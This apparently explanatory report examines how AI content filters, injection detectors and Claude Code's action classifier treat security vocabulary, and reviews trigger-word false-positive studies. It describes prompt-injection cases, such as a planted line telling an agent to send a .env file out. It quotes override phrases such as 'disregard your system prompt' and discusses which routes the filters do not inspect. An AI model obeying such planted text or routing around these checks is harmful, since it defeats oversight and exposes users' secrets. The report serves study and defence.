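# How content filters treat security vocabulary in tool outputs and uploaded files

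## Filters, refusals and security vocabulary: the basic terms

Companies that offer AI language models also run content filters, which are automated systems, separate from the model that answers, that screen its input or output text. The filters are meant to stop people from using a model for serious harm, such as a cyberattack, and to protect users from attackers who plant instructions in web pages and files. Filters sometimes flag or block a harmless text or action, which is called a false positive. Computer security is an obvious place to look for false positives because its documents are full of security vocabulary, the technical words that both attackers and defenders use, such as "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass".

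In the June 2026 forum post *Claude's Filters Are a Bit Over The Top*, Hanto described using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while studying for Security+, a professional certificate in computer security. Hanto used it to extract text from screenshots of a textbook and put it into a study guide, but Claude's content filter flagged the text as a potential policy violation. When Hanto sent the extracted text straight to a file instead of through the chat, nothing stopped it. Hanto concluded that the security terms had looked suspicious out of context, and that the filter checks chat input but not file writes.

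The student's experience does not show whether the words caused the block. It also does not show whether it matters if someone pastes a text, uploads it, has a program return it or has it written to a file.

Any textbook for the Security+ exam has to cover ransomware, rootkits, keyloggers, logic bombs, buffer overflows and privilege escalation, because they are in the exam objectives published by CompTIA (2023), the body behind the exam. But copying a textbook page word for word also reproduces a published book, and Anthropic has a filter for that. According to Anthropic's *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?*, the message generally results from efforts to keep Claude from reproducing existing material, and implies no judgement about whether the content is appropriate. Hanto did not quote the error message, but a scanned chapter on the history of gardening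 might have been blocked too.

### How text reaches the model

A model answers from its context, which is everything sent to it for one answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the context includes the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever set up the service), every message so far, any images and documents, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. An uploaded file therefore becomes part of the context, just as pasted text does.

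An agent is a model that can also produce structured requests to run programs, called tools. Each request, or tool call, names a tool and supplies the details. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs anything on its own. Software on the user's side or on Anthropic's servers runs the tool. The program's output, such as the text of a file, is the tool result, which goes back to the model.

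Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a session in which a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. The software sends Claude the request with the standing instructions and tool descriptions. Claude replies with a tool call to run the tests, and the result shows three failures. It asks to read two files and receives their text. It then makes one call to edit a file and another to rerun the tests. Once they pass, Claude answers without a tool call, which ends the loop.

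That one instruction took four rounds, and each new request repeated the earlier messages, Claude's responses and the tool results. The two files that arrived in the second round were therefore still in the context in the third and fourth, though the user had not typed any of their text. A security document, such as a malware report, can enter the context in the same way.

Text can reach a file with or without passing through the model. When the model composes the file, it generates all the text inside a tool call. When a text-extraction program saves its own output to disk, the text may never pass through the model, so a filter on the model's input and output would have nothing to check. Hanto describes output going directly to a file, which fits the second case better. If that is what happened, the experience is not evidence that a filter ignores file writes, because the model never wrote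 the file.

### Four systems that users call "the filter"

A misuse classifier is a content filter designed to detect requests or answers that could help someone do harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers built from Claude models, some specially trained and others only given instructions. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm. When one detects a likely violation, Anthropic can steer Claude's response by adding instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the response entirely.

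Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes safeguards that target two kinds of work. The first is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. The second is high-risk dual use, which serves both attack and defence, such as exploiting a vulnerability.

What the user sees depends on the product. A developer's program receives a normal response marked with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category, such as "cyber". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless security work can also trigger that category. In Claude's own apps, users usually see a notice that the conversation has switched models, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes. In this switch, called a fallback, the system sends the blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. OpenAI tells its users to expect a message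 about additional safety checks, followed by "This content can't be shown" if the answer does not pass. It says such a notice does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation.

An injection detector looks for text that gives the model instructions its user did not give. A web page might contain a line telling the model to ignore its previous orders and download a script. The detector described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* scans tool results before the model reads them. When it finds a suspicious passage, it lets the document through but warns the model to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. Since the warning goes to the model, the user may not notice it. Such a detector is more likely to wrongly flag an article that quotes an injection attack than a glossary of malware, which contains no instructions to the model.

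The action classifier determines whether an agent's next tool call may run. In Claude Code's auto mode, it replaces the need for the user to approve commands one by one. It checks for dangerous actions, such as mass deletion or sending private data to an outside service. Anthropic's guide to permission modes lists reading, reviewing and writing security-related code among the actions the classifier allows by default. When the classifier blocks an action, the user gets a notification and can approve the action under the "Recently blocked" tab. Claude receives the reason for the block and can try another approach.

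The action classifier is a language model that reads part of the session, and a separate safety check can refuse the classifier's own request. Claude Code then blocks the action without showing the notification or adding the entry to the tab, so the user may blame the wrong system.

Finally, the answering model can decline a request itself. This is called a model refusal, and it arrives as ordinary text. The terminology can be confusing because Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* uses the label "refusal" for a stop by a classifier, even though the model may not have declined anything, and classes the model's own refusals as standard text responses. A developer who searches a log for that label will find the classifier's blocks but miss Claude's own refusals. A monitor that watches only for errors will miss the classifier's blocks, because they reach the program as successful responses.

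A misuse classifier or the filter against copying probably stopped the student. Anthropic lists the copying filter separately among Claude Code's errors. When it triggers, the software tries once more, then shows "Output blocked by content filtering policy". Hanto's wording fits either, since "content filter" resembles that message and "potential policy violation" is close to how Anthropic describes what its misuse classifiers detect. The injection detector is a less likely cause because it adds warnings. The action classifier is also unlikely, because it deals with actions and Hanto would have had to switch it on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) dates the change of default to 14 August, two months after the post. A model refusal would have read as a reply from Claude.

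### Thresholds and error rates

Many classifiers give each item a score and flag items that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful items but also more harmless ones. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful items that it lets through.

One way to choose a threshold is to decide first how many false positives are acceptable. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares moderation models this way, using for each the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of safe items. The paper's own model then catches 78.6% of harmful requests, a miss rate of about 21%, and the next best model catches 66.1%. Models with similar scores on F1, a standard summary measure, can differ widely under this limit. A DeepSeek model has an F1 score of 88.5%, against 88.8%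 for the Iris model, but catches only 46.6% of harmful requests.

The two errors also trade off against each other in deployed systems. Claude Code's action classifier has a fast first stage, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking, and a second stage that reasons step by step about whatever the first has flagged. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls, and adding the second stage reduced that false-positive rate to 0.4%. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted, though Anthropic had only 52 such actions to test on.

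A filter's precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Reviewers can't calculate it from the detection and false-positive rates alone, because it also depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a filter screens a million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and it catches 99% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so about 9% of its 10,980 flags are correct.

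In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests caught and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f).

Catching every harmful request would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave 999 false flags and raise precision to about 50%.

The base-rate problem, long familiar to people who build intrusion detectors, makes filters look more accurate in tests than they are in use. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, audited a commercial filter for fraud and bullying with test sets in which about half the messages were harmful. In the English set on social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), the filter's precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 95.7%. If only 1% of real messages were harmful, precision could be as low as 8.3%. That figure takes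 the unfavourable end of the error margins for both the catch rate and the false-positive rate.

Precision matters most to the people who review the flags. Someone with a harmless request cares about the false-positive rate. In the worked example, their request has, on average, a 1 in 100 chance of being blocked, however rare real attackers are.

### Why security is a hard case

A false-positive rate measured on general traffic is a poor guide to how often a filter will block a security team's harmless requests. Suppose that, in the same example, 1 in 100 of the harmless requests concerns security. That makes 9,990 requests, the same as the number of false flags. In the extreme case, a filter could block all of these requests and no other harmless ones, and its false-positive rate would still be 1%.

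Content filters may be especially prone to errors on text that contains security vocabulary. An incident report might record that an intruder sent a payload through an unpatched web form, opened a shell, escalated privileges and bypassed the antivirus software. The intruder's notes would record the same steps in mostly the same words. A word is a trigger word for a filter if its mere presence makes the filter more likely to flag a text. A filter that relied on trigger words could hardly distinguish the two documents.

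Shared vocabulary caused some false positives in Tuzhykov's test but did not make them inevitable. The filter flagged 10 of 171 harmless messages that kept most of the words of a harmful one and dropped only the harmful element, and none of the 133 educational or protective texts, such as warnings about scams. These were synthetic messages about fraud, gambling and bullying, though. Technical security may well be harder, because a defender's analysis of an exploit can contain the working exploit, whereas a warning about a scam is of little use to a scammer. The content is then a problem as well as the vocabulary, and even a filter that interpreted the document perfectly would also need information about who wanted it.

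A document doesn't show who is reading it or why. When a person pastes in a report, they usually include a sentence or two about their purpose. When an agent opens the same report as one of forty files in a folder, the tool result contains only the report. The user may have stated a purpose many rounds earlier, or may only have asked for a summary of the folder. A stated purpose is weak evidence anyway, since an attacker can also type "I am a defender". Providers therefore look beyond the text. Anthropic considers what it calls account trust signals, and through its *Cyber Verification Program* it checks who security professionals are before it loosens the classifiers for them.

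Providers also block some harmless work deliberately. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* calls the blocking safeguards on Fable, a family of highly capable models, "intentionally broad". The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that a provider blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. A student whose study notes are blocked sees the same notice whether the notes fall inside this margin or the classifier has misread them.

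## What providers' documents say is inspected and blocked

Hanto's explanation was that the filter checks what a user puts into the chat and ignores what goes into a file. Anthropic has published enough about its filters to test most of this explanation, but OpenAI has published much less. Neither company releases its classifiers or their thresholds, so the documents mainly show which text a filter receives and what the company wants it to block. It is hard to tell from them how often a filter makes mistakes.

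### Claude's misuse classifiers

Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Fable models, and its help article says these checks cover "everything the model reads, not just your latest message". The article lists memory (notes that Claude keeps from earlier conversations), connectors (links to outside services such as a shared drive), web search results and files. Anthropic says the same about Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A malware report in web search results can therefore trigger a block even if the user typed nothing about security.

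The statement plainly covers tool results, even though that list doesn't name them, because an agent receives files and search results as tool results and the model reads all of them. Earlier turns can also trigger the safeguards. Anthropic warns people who switch back to Fable after a fallback that the safeguards may act again if the original request is still in the conversation.

Claude's cyber classifiers probably inspect the developer's instructions as well. Another Claude classifier blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, and Anthropic tells developers whose requests it blocks to check their system prompts, tool descriptions and skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load) for the wording responsible. Anthropic gives no such advice for the cyber classifiers, but they are unlikely to receive less of the request.

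Anthropic doesn't specify whether a classifier receives the whole context at once or in pieces, or whether a sentence in a file weighs as much as a sentence from the user. Both matter a great deal for security documents. A user's request to summarize an incident report gives some evidence of purpose, but a filter that scores the report alone can use only its vocabulary and technical content.

The classifiers also check what Claude writes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they act when someone asks for a potentially harmful cybersecurity task or when the model produces potentially harmful output. They can stop an answer before it begins or partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output.

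Anthropic doesn't say directly whether "output" includes the text of a file that Claude is writing, but it very likely does. A tool call is part of what the model generates, and Anthropic's instructions for continuing after a stop partway through an answer cover tool calls that the stopped model had already produced. Also, an agent asked to write ransomware would normally put the code into a file, so a misuse classifier that ignored file contents would miss the most obvious case.

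The filter against copying is narrower. Anthropic calls it the API's output content filter, and it stops Claude's response as it streams. By that description, a textbook page in the input shouldn't trigger the filter until Claude starts to reproduce the page.

Administrators on Claude's Enterprise plan can also set up a policy check that denies requests because of their content. Claude Code then shows the denial with the administrators' own instructions. The company's administrators are the people to ask about such a message, since Anthropic's classifiers may not have been involved.

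### What auto mode reads

Claude Code's auto mode has two filters, an injection detector that examines what Claude is about to read and an action classifier that examines what Claude is about to do.

The detector runs on Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's early 2026 engineering post on the design, it scans file reads, web pages, shell command output and responses from outside tools before any of them enters Claude's context. Anthropic's later announcement that auto mode would become the default and its current guide, *Choose a permission mode*, describe the same detector and agree with the post. These passages discuss only material that tools bring in, so they leave open whether the detector also scans a document that the user pastes.

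The action classifier receives far less. In the original design, it received only the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. Anthropic removed Claude's prose so that it couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for instance by stating that the user had implicitly approved a deletion.

Tool results are left out of the classifier's input because hostile text usually gets into a session through them. Suppose an attacker plants a line in a file telling the agent to send the project's ".env" file, which often holds passwords and keys, to a web address for "validation". Claude reads the line and produces a command to send the file. The classifier never receives the planted line, so the line can't mislead it. It receives the command and the user messages, in which nobody asked for secrets to be sent anywhere, and together these are enough to justify a block.

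Anthropic also tried giving the classifier Claude's prose and the tool results, but it performed worse on a test set of actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for Claude's own framing. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested, because it had no record of the requests.

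One drawback of this design is false positives. If Claude looks up a job's name on a server and then tries to cancel that job, the classifier can't tell whether the name came from the lookup or was made up. The current guide describes a related block on bulk deletions. If a command identifies its target only by a variable whose value came from earlier command output, the classifier blocks it because it can't check what would be deleted. Claude can clear the block by repeating the command with the full path. Neither case involves security vocabulary, so trigger words don't explain every block in auto mode.

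The current guide describes the same design with a few changes. The classifier now also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project, and no longer receives calls that only look something up, such as file reads and searches. Before a command that would discard any unsaved work, Claude Code tells the classifier whether any exists. Developers can attach a note to a tool result for the classifier to read.

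Anthropic's configuration guide limits its statement about withheld output to requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. Anthropic's list of Claude Code errors shows that the company's servers can now carry out the review instead, and the guide's statement doesn't cover that arrangement.

### Why a file can pass when written and fail when run

In auto mode, Claude can write and edit most files inside the project folder without a classifier check. Anthropic's reasons are that checks would slow down routine coding, which consists largely of edits, and that the user can review edits afterwards through version control. The classifier does check writes outside the project folder and writes to protected paths, such as the repository's internal records and Claude's own configuration.

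The classifier evaluates what Claude has written only when Claude tries to run it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real effect rather than the wording of the command, so if Claude runs a script it wrote, the classifier evaluates the script itself. If the script would assemble another command, the classifier works out that command and evaluates it before anything runs. It can do this because the session includes Claude's earlier tool call, which contains the script's full text.

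The text of a script that Claude has downloaded reaches the session only as a tool result, if at all. Auto mode's default rules block downloading code and executing it.

The action classifier is therefore fairly unlikely to cause trouble for a student or an analyst. Claude can write a study guide that explains how a reverse shell gives an intruder remote control of a machine, and save it in the project folder without a check by the action classifier. If Claude then tried to open a reverse shell that exposed a local service to the internet, the default rules would block it. The misuse classifier, by contrast, treats some text as harmful whether or not anyone runs it, because a person could use it elsewhere.

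A separate safety check can also refuse the action classifier's request. Claude Code then denies the action, which may be as routine as running a spelling checker. Anthropic attributes these refusals to earlier content in the conversation, and retrying won't help because each request includes the same content.

When Claude Code sends the request, the action classifier receives user messages and tool calls but no tool results. A malware report pasted into the chat could therefore block later actions in this way, while the same report opened by a tool should not, unless Claude copies passages from it into a file, which would put them in a tool call. Anthropic doesn't draw this conclusion in its documents.

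### OpenAI's safeguards and the cloud guardrails

OpenAI has separate safeguards for Codex, its coding agent, and for its developer API. *Cyber Safety* covers Codex. It describes classifier-based monitors that look for signs of suspicious cyber activity and send high-risk traffic to a less capable model. The document concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, and the details may have changed since. At that time OpenAI also applied checks to whole accounts, so a user might be switched to the less capable model for reasons that had little to do with their latest message. OpenAI planned to replace most of these account-level checks with checks on single requests.

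OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes cumulative monitoring of API use. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to the model, and requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". One user's activity can cause a developer's entire organisation to lose access. If the developer gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI may instead suspend only that user, after warnings and a review by a person.

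OpenAI adds checks on individual requests for customers whose data it has agreed not to retain, and the error can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats these customers differently, but it presumably has less stored traffic to review later.

OpenAI doesn't specify in either document whether its monitors read tool results, uploaded files or the contents of files that the model writes. It refers to "traffic" and "activity", which could include all of these. The full context reaches OpenAI's servers with each request, so the monitors could read it. This shows only that such monitoring is possible, which is a much weaker claim than Anthropic's about Fable and Opus.

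OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review each proposed tool call against the work they have approved, and to refuse the call if the review is unavailable. It treats this review as the developers' responsibility, separate from its own API safeguards.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell filters that a developer can place around a model, through Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Model Armor. How the developer connects the filter largely determines what it receives. An application that runs Claude on one of these clouds may therefore contain a filter that Anthropic's documents don't mention, and only the developer can say whether it screens tool results.

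### One textbook page by five routes

The table shows what happens to a page on malware from a Security+ textbook as it passes through Claude Code, with a current Opus or Fable model and auto mode on. "Documented" means Anthropic has published the point, at least in general terms. "Inferred" means the point follows from how the system works.

| Route | Misuse classifier | Injection detector | Action classifier |
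|---|---|---|---|
| The user pastes the page | Receives it (documented) | Not stated | Receives it when checking an action (documented) |
| The user uploads the page as a file | Receives it (documented) | Not stated | Not stated |
| A tool reads the page from disk | Receives it (documented) | Receives it (documented) | Doesn't receive it if Claude Code sends the request (documented) |
| Claude writes the page to a file in a tool call | Receives it as output (inferred) | Doesn't receive it (inferred) | Skips an edit inside the project, but has the text at later checks (documented) |
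| A program saves the page and Claude never reads it | Doesn't receive it (inferred) | Doesn't receive it (inferred) | Receives only the command that starts the program (inferred) |

Anthropic's statement about the misuse classifier covers the whole context, so it applies equally to the first three routes. Anthropic doesn't describe more lenient treatment for files or tool results.

When Claude writes the page itself, filters can inspect the text twice, first as output while Claude generates the tool call and then as input in the next round of the agent's loop. The filter against copying could also act on the text, since Claude would be reproducing a published book.

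On the last route, the text bypasses the model. But if the program also prints the text to the screen, or Claude later opens the file to check it, the text reaches the model as a tool result. Claude can't correct or summarise text it hasn't read, so this route is only good for copying.

Antivirus software on the user's own machine may still scan a saved file for signs of malware. That software has no connection with Claude. If it quarantines the file, the notice comes from the antivirus program or the operating system, and changing the request to Claude won't help.

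Hanto is right that the filter checks chat input, but the misuse classifiers also cover files, search results and, in all likelihood, everything Claude writes. Hanto's claim that file writes go unchecked is probably wrong for any file that Claude composes itself.

The comparison that convinced Hanto also can't show whether the vocabulary or the copying triggered the block, because Claude was apparently typing out the page in the first attempt but not in the second. The second attempt may also have succeeded by chance. Claude Code automatically retries after a copying block, which would be pointless if the second attempt never got through, so one success after one failure is weak evidence that the route mattered.

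It is also unclear when any filter first received the text of Hanto's pages. The pages were screenshots, and Anthropic's articles on model switching list files but don't mention text inside images. If the classifiers can't read screenshots, the first readable copy of the page was the one Claude typed. Hanto also posted in June 2026, and the articles now cover models that Anthropic released later, so the filter Hanto encountered may have scanned less than today's does.

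### What the cyber classifiers should stop

After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic published a fairly detailed policy on what its filters should react to. The policy sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

Prohibited use is work that helps attackers far more than defenders, and Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block all of it. The category includes ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, data theft, phishing that delivers malware, and developing, modifying or debugging malware. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of this work, such as evading antivirus software to test it, but blocks that work too because of the potential harm.

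High-risk dual use covers much of the daily work of security professionals. Organisations hire penetration testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses. These testers break in, escalate their privileges and move from machine to machine as a criminal would. The difference is who does the work and with whose permission. Anthropic expects to block this work on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust.

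Low-risk dual use covers work that is more defensive than offensive, such as scanning publicly accessible systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks "a large fraction" of them.

Anthropic doesn't intend to block anything in the benign category. The category includes secure coding, log analysis, threat hunting, incident response, malware reverse engineering (taking malware apart to learn what it does), questions about historical vulnerabilities, certifications and education, and discussion of security practices that textbooks describe. A Security+ study guide clearly fits. If a misuse classifier with this policy stopped Hanto, the block went against the policy's stated intention.

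The boundaries are hard to apply. Debugging and malware reverse engineering are benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. Analysts often run a malicious program in a debugger to learn what it does, so a classifier must distinguish studying the program from repairing it, based on a few lines of conversation.

The four categories classify activities, so they are also hard to apply to documents. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an incident report that describes privilege escalation. The activity, incident response, is benign, but the report describes a high-risk technique in detail. Anthropic's list doesn't specify how a classifier should weigh the request against the document. A filter that gave more weight to the document would block many requests to read security material for defensive purposes.

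The policy also differs between models. Anthropic says a request to Opus 5 or 5.5 may fall back when classifiers flag exploit generation, penetration testing or the search for vulnerabilities in binaries (compiled programs without readable source code), but searching source code for vulnerabilities is allowed. On Fable, Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates even for routine cybersecurity tasks. The same report could therefore pass on one model and trigger a fallback on another.

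### The safety margin and malware analysis

Much of that difference comes from the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and that it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin is also meant to limit the harm from jailbreaks, the unusual prompts people use to get around safeguards. A weak jailbreak may only slightly shift the boundary of what the classifiers block. If the blocked requests nearest the boundary are mostly harmless, then so is most of what the jailbreak lets through.

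Anthropic had a strong reason to prefer false positives to misses after Fable 5's first weeks. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. It classed the behaviour as routine defensive work, though the margin should have blocked it. But the researchers' report had already reached the US government, which placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

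By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, on top of those flagged because of the margin set at launch. Anthropic's choice is understandable, because one low-risk miss had contributed to more than two weeks without its best public model, while a false positive usually means that a user loses some time and gets a less capable answer. The extra false positives most affect users whose ordinary work is close to what the classifier blocks.

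Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, a guide to Fable 5, calls the checks "deliberately conservative" and states that Anthropic tuned them for robustness first, so harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any output, but only in the categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these were biology, the development of competing AI models and the extraction of reasoning. The billing rule gives no figures, but the absence of cybersecurity from this list suggests that Anthropic measures more false positives for it than for biology.

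The list for Fable 5 classifies malware reverse engineering as a benign use. In October 2026, however, Anthropic told applicants to its Cyber Verification Program that the safety classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt work "like malware analysis or exploit validation."

Both statements can be true. The earlier one describes what Anthropic wants the classifiers to do, and it acknowledges that harmless work will sometimes fall inside the safety margin. The October warning also covers a wider range of models. Another Anthropic description of the program, which mentions the newer Mythos 5.2, lists exploit validation and authorised penetration tests as examples of work that Claude may block, but not malware analysis. Since these are only examples, the omission is weak evidence of any change in policy.

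In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI groups malware analysis and threat intelligence (the study of attackers and their methods) with penetration testing, as defensive work that can also enable harm. It warns that such work may set off its monitors. A malware analyst should therefore expect some interruptions from either company, although only Anthropic has called malware analysis benign.

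## Controlled experiments with trigger words

Providers' documents describe what a filter should stop, but they can't show whether a single word can trigger one. Testing that requires an experiment in which every text is harmless and only the words change. Researchers have run several since 2024. Most tested publicly downloadable injection detectors or small open models trained to resist injected instructions. Most also used words typical of injection attacks, such as "ignore", "override" and "bypass", only some of which are common in malware reports.

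### How a classifier learns a shortcut

A developer trains an injection detector on texts labelled "attack" or "harmless", adjusting it to make fewer errors on those labels. The labels don't include the reason a text is an attack, so the detector can reduce its errors by relying on any feature that separates the two groups, such as the presence of a particular word.

Suppose a detector's training set holds 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts. The word "ignore" appears in 600 of the attacks, because many attackers tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, but in only 10 of the harmless texts. A detector that flags every text containing "ignore" classifies 1,590 of the 2,000 correctly, regardless of what the texts mean. The 10 harmless exceptions are too few to make much difference in training. After release, the detector also flags harmless questions about how to ignore whitespace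 when comparing two versions of a file. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, state the effect formally by comparing a model before and after training against injection attacks:

P(f′ refuses x | x contains w) ≫ P(f refuses x | x contains w)

Here f is the model before the training, f′ is the same model afterwards, x is a text and w is a trigger word. The vertical bar means "given that", and ≫ means "is much greater than".

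Comparing refusals before and after training can mislead, because the training may have made the model refuse more of everything. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also compares harmless texts that contain the word with harmless texts that don't. Subtracting the rise in refusals on harmless texts without the word from the rise on those with it gives a fairer measure of the word's effect.

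*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports the word weights of a very simple detector, which adds up the weights of the words in a text and converts the total into a probability that the text is an injection. Common words such as "and" and "you" have the heaviest weights, probably because of the style of the attack texts. The next heaviest belong to words that anyone writing about AI security would use, including "system", "tool", "instructions", "disregard" and "hidden".

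A question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky got a probability of 0.717, and a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking got 0.850. Both are requests a defender would make. Researchers can't read the weights of larger detectors in the same way, but the two larger ones in the study also flagged too many harmless texts.

### The NotInject test

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built the test that later studies keep reusing. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injection attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, then picked out the words that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and three people with security expertise removed words with no particular link to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences around the remaining words, 113 each with one, two and three trigger words.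 Li and Liu checked the sentences with the model and then by hand.

ProtectAI v2, one of the best open detectors at the time, flagged 24% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52% of those with two and 54% of those with three, compared with 14% of ordinary harmless requests. GPT-4o, a much larger model that Li and Liu used as a detector, flagged 4%, 14% and 21% of the same three groups. Meta's PromptGuard flagged nearly every sentence in the test, but it also flagged 73% of ordinary requests, so its result is poor evidence about trigger words.

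Subject matter could also explain why flagging rose with the number of trigger words. Only 16 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word concern technical subjects such as programming, compared with 41 of the sentences with three. Everyday questions fall from 58 to 19. A detector that flagged technical text more readily would also have produced a rise, even if the extra trigger words had no effect.

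Li and Liu's retraining experiment is better evidence that the training examples cause the false positives. They ran their detector, InjecGuard, on each item in its vocabulary separately. A single word can't be an attack, so any word the detector flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged words, and retrained the detector from scratch with these texts added. The false positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose from 76.0% to 77.4%. With 2,000 added texts, the false positive rate fell to 7.4%, but the detector caught only 71.1% of attacks.

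In an earlier step of the same work, Li and Liu added 435 attacks in formats that were rare in their data, such as emails, log files and configuration files. The detector caught more attacks, but its false positive rate on NotInject rose from 24.8% to 35.7%. Adding attack examples can therefore strengthen a shortcut if the developer doesn't also add harmless examples to balance them.

### Taking the words out again

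To test the effect of trigger words directly, Li and colleagues ran five injection detectors on the 113 NotInject sentences that each contain three trigger words, then removed those words and ran the detectors again. They also measured how often each detector flagged ordinary harmless prompts.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | With three trigger words | Same sentences, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
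| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the trigger words eliminated more than half of ProtectAI v2's false positives, but fewer than a fifth of those from Lakera Guard, a commercial product. Something else about the sentences, perhaps their subjects or the way GPT-4o-mini writes, must account for most of the gap between Lakera Guard's first and second columns. Comparing NotInject with ordinary prompts can therefore greatly overstate the effect of the words.

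Even the deletion test doesn't fully isolate the effect of a trigger word. Removing "ignore" from "Can I ignore this warning?" makes the sentence ungrammatical and changes its meaning. Li and colleagues also describe a better design, in which they insert either a trigger word or a random technical term of similar length into the same prompt. They report that the random terms didn't raise refusals, but they give no figures for them. In their abstract, they attribute a rise of up to 50% to a single inserted word. The nearest figure in their results is Lakera Guard's 49.4 points, which is the difference between sentences with three trigger words and a different set of prompts.

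Results for a commercial filter may also go out of date. In Li and Liu's 2024 test, Lakera Guard flagged about 20% of the same 113 sentences, compared with 58.5% in the later study. The figure for ProtectAI v2 was 54% both times. Lakera may have changed its product, but the two studies' results for FMOPS and Deepset also differ somewhat, so a difference in set-up could also explain the gap.

The study also covers StruQ and SecAlign, two methods of training a model to ignore instructions hidden in the data it processes. In this test the models had to classify each text as an injection or not, so a "refusal" here means wrongly labeling a text as an injection. SecAlign training on Llama 3, an open Meta model, raised the error rate on the trigger-word sentences from 7.1% to 15.9% and lowered it on ordinary prompts from 2.2% to zero. By the combined measure, the trigger words account for a rise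 of 11 percentage points.

On Mistral, another small open model, StruQ raised the rate from 2.7% to 15.0% on trigger-word sentences and from 0.9% to 11.0% on ordinary prompts, so the trigger words account for only about 2 points of the increase. SecAlign on Mistral flagged none of the 113 sentences, so the same training method produced a clear word effect in one model and none in the other.

### The same words in different requests

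Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tested whether the surrounding text matters in *CAPTURE*. They put NotInject's trigger words in harmless requests to six kinds of assistant, covering shopping, travel, films, shares, Covid questions and Python programming. Each prompt starts with an ordinary request, continues with a phrase built around trigger words and ends with a second harmless request. In one, the user asks how Python functions work and then, "once that's obeyed", for a demonstration.

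ProtectAI v2 flagged 27% of these prompts for the Python assistant, 43% for the film and Covid assistants and 82% for the travel assistant. The trigger words come from one list, so a detector that responded only to them should have had similar rates across assistants. Deepset's detector showed the reverse pattern, flagging every harmless Python prompt and only 17% of the travel prompts. ProtectAI's low rate for Python therefore doesn't show that a programming context generally makes detectors less likely to flag words like "override".

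The study's most striking figures are probably unreliable. Kholkar and Ahuja report that InjecGuard flagged at least 98% of harmless prompts in five of the six settings, but only 0.88% in Python. In those five settings, it also missed at least 98% of the attacks. Reversing its answers there would make nearly all of them correct, so a labeling mix-up is a likelier explanation than extreme sensitivity to words.

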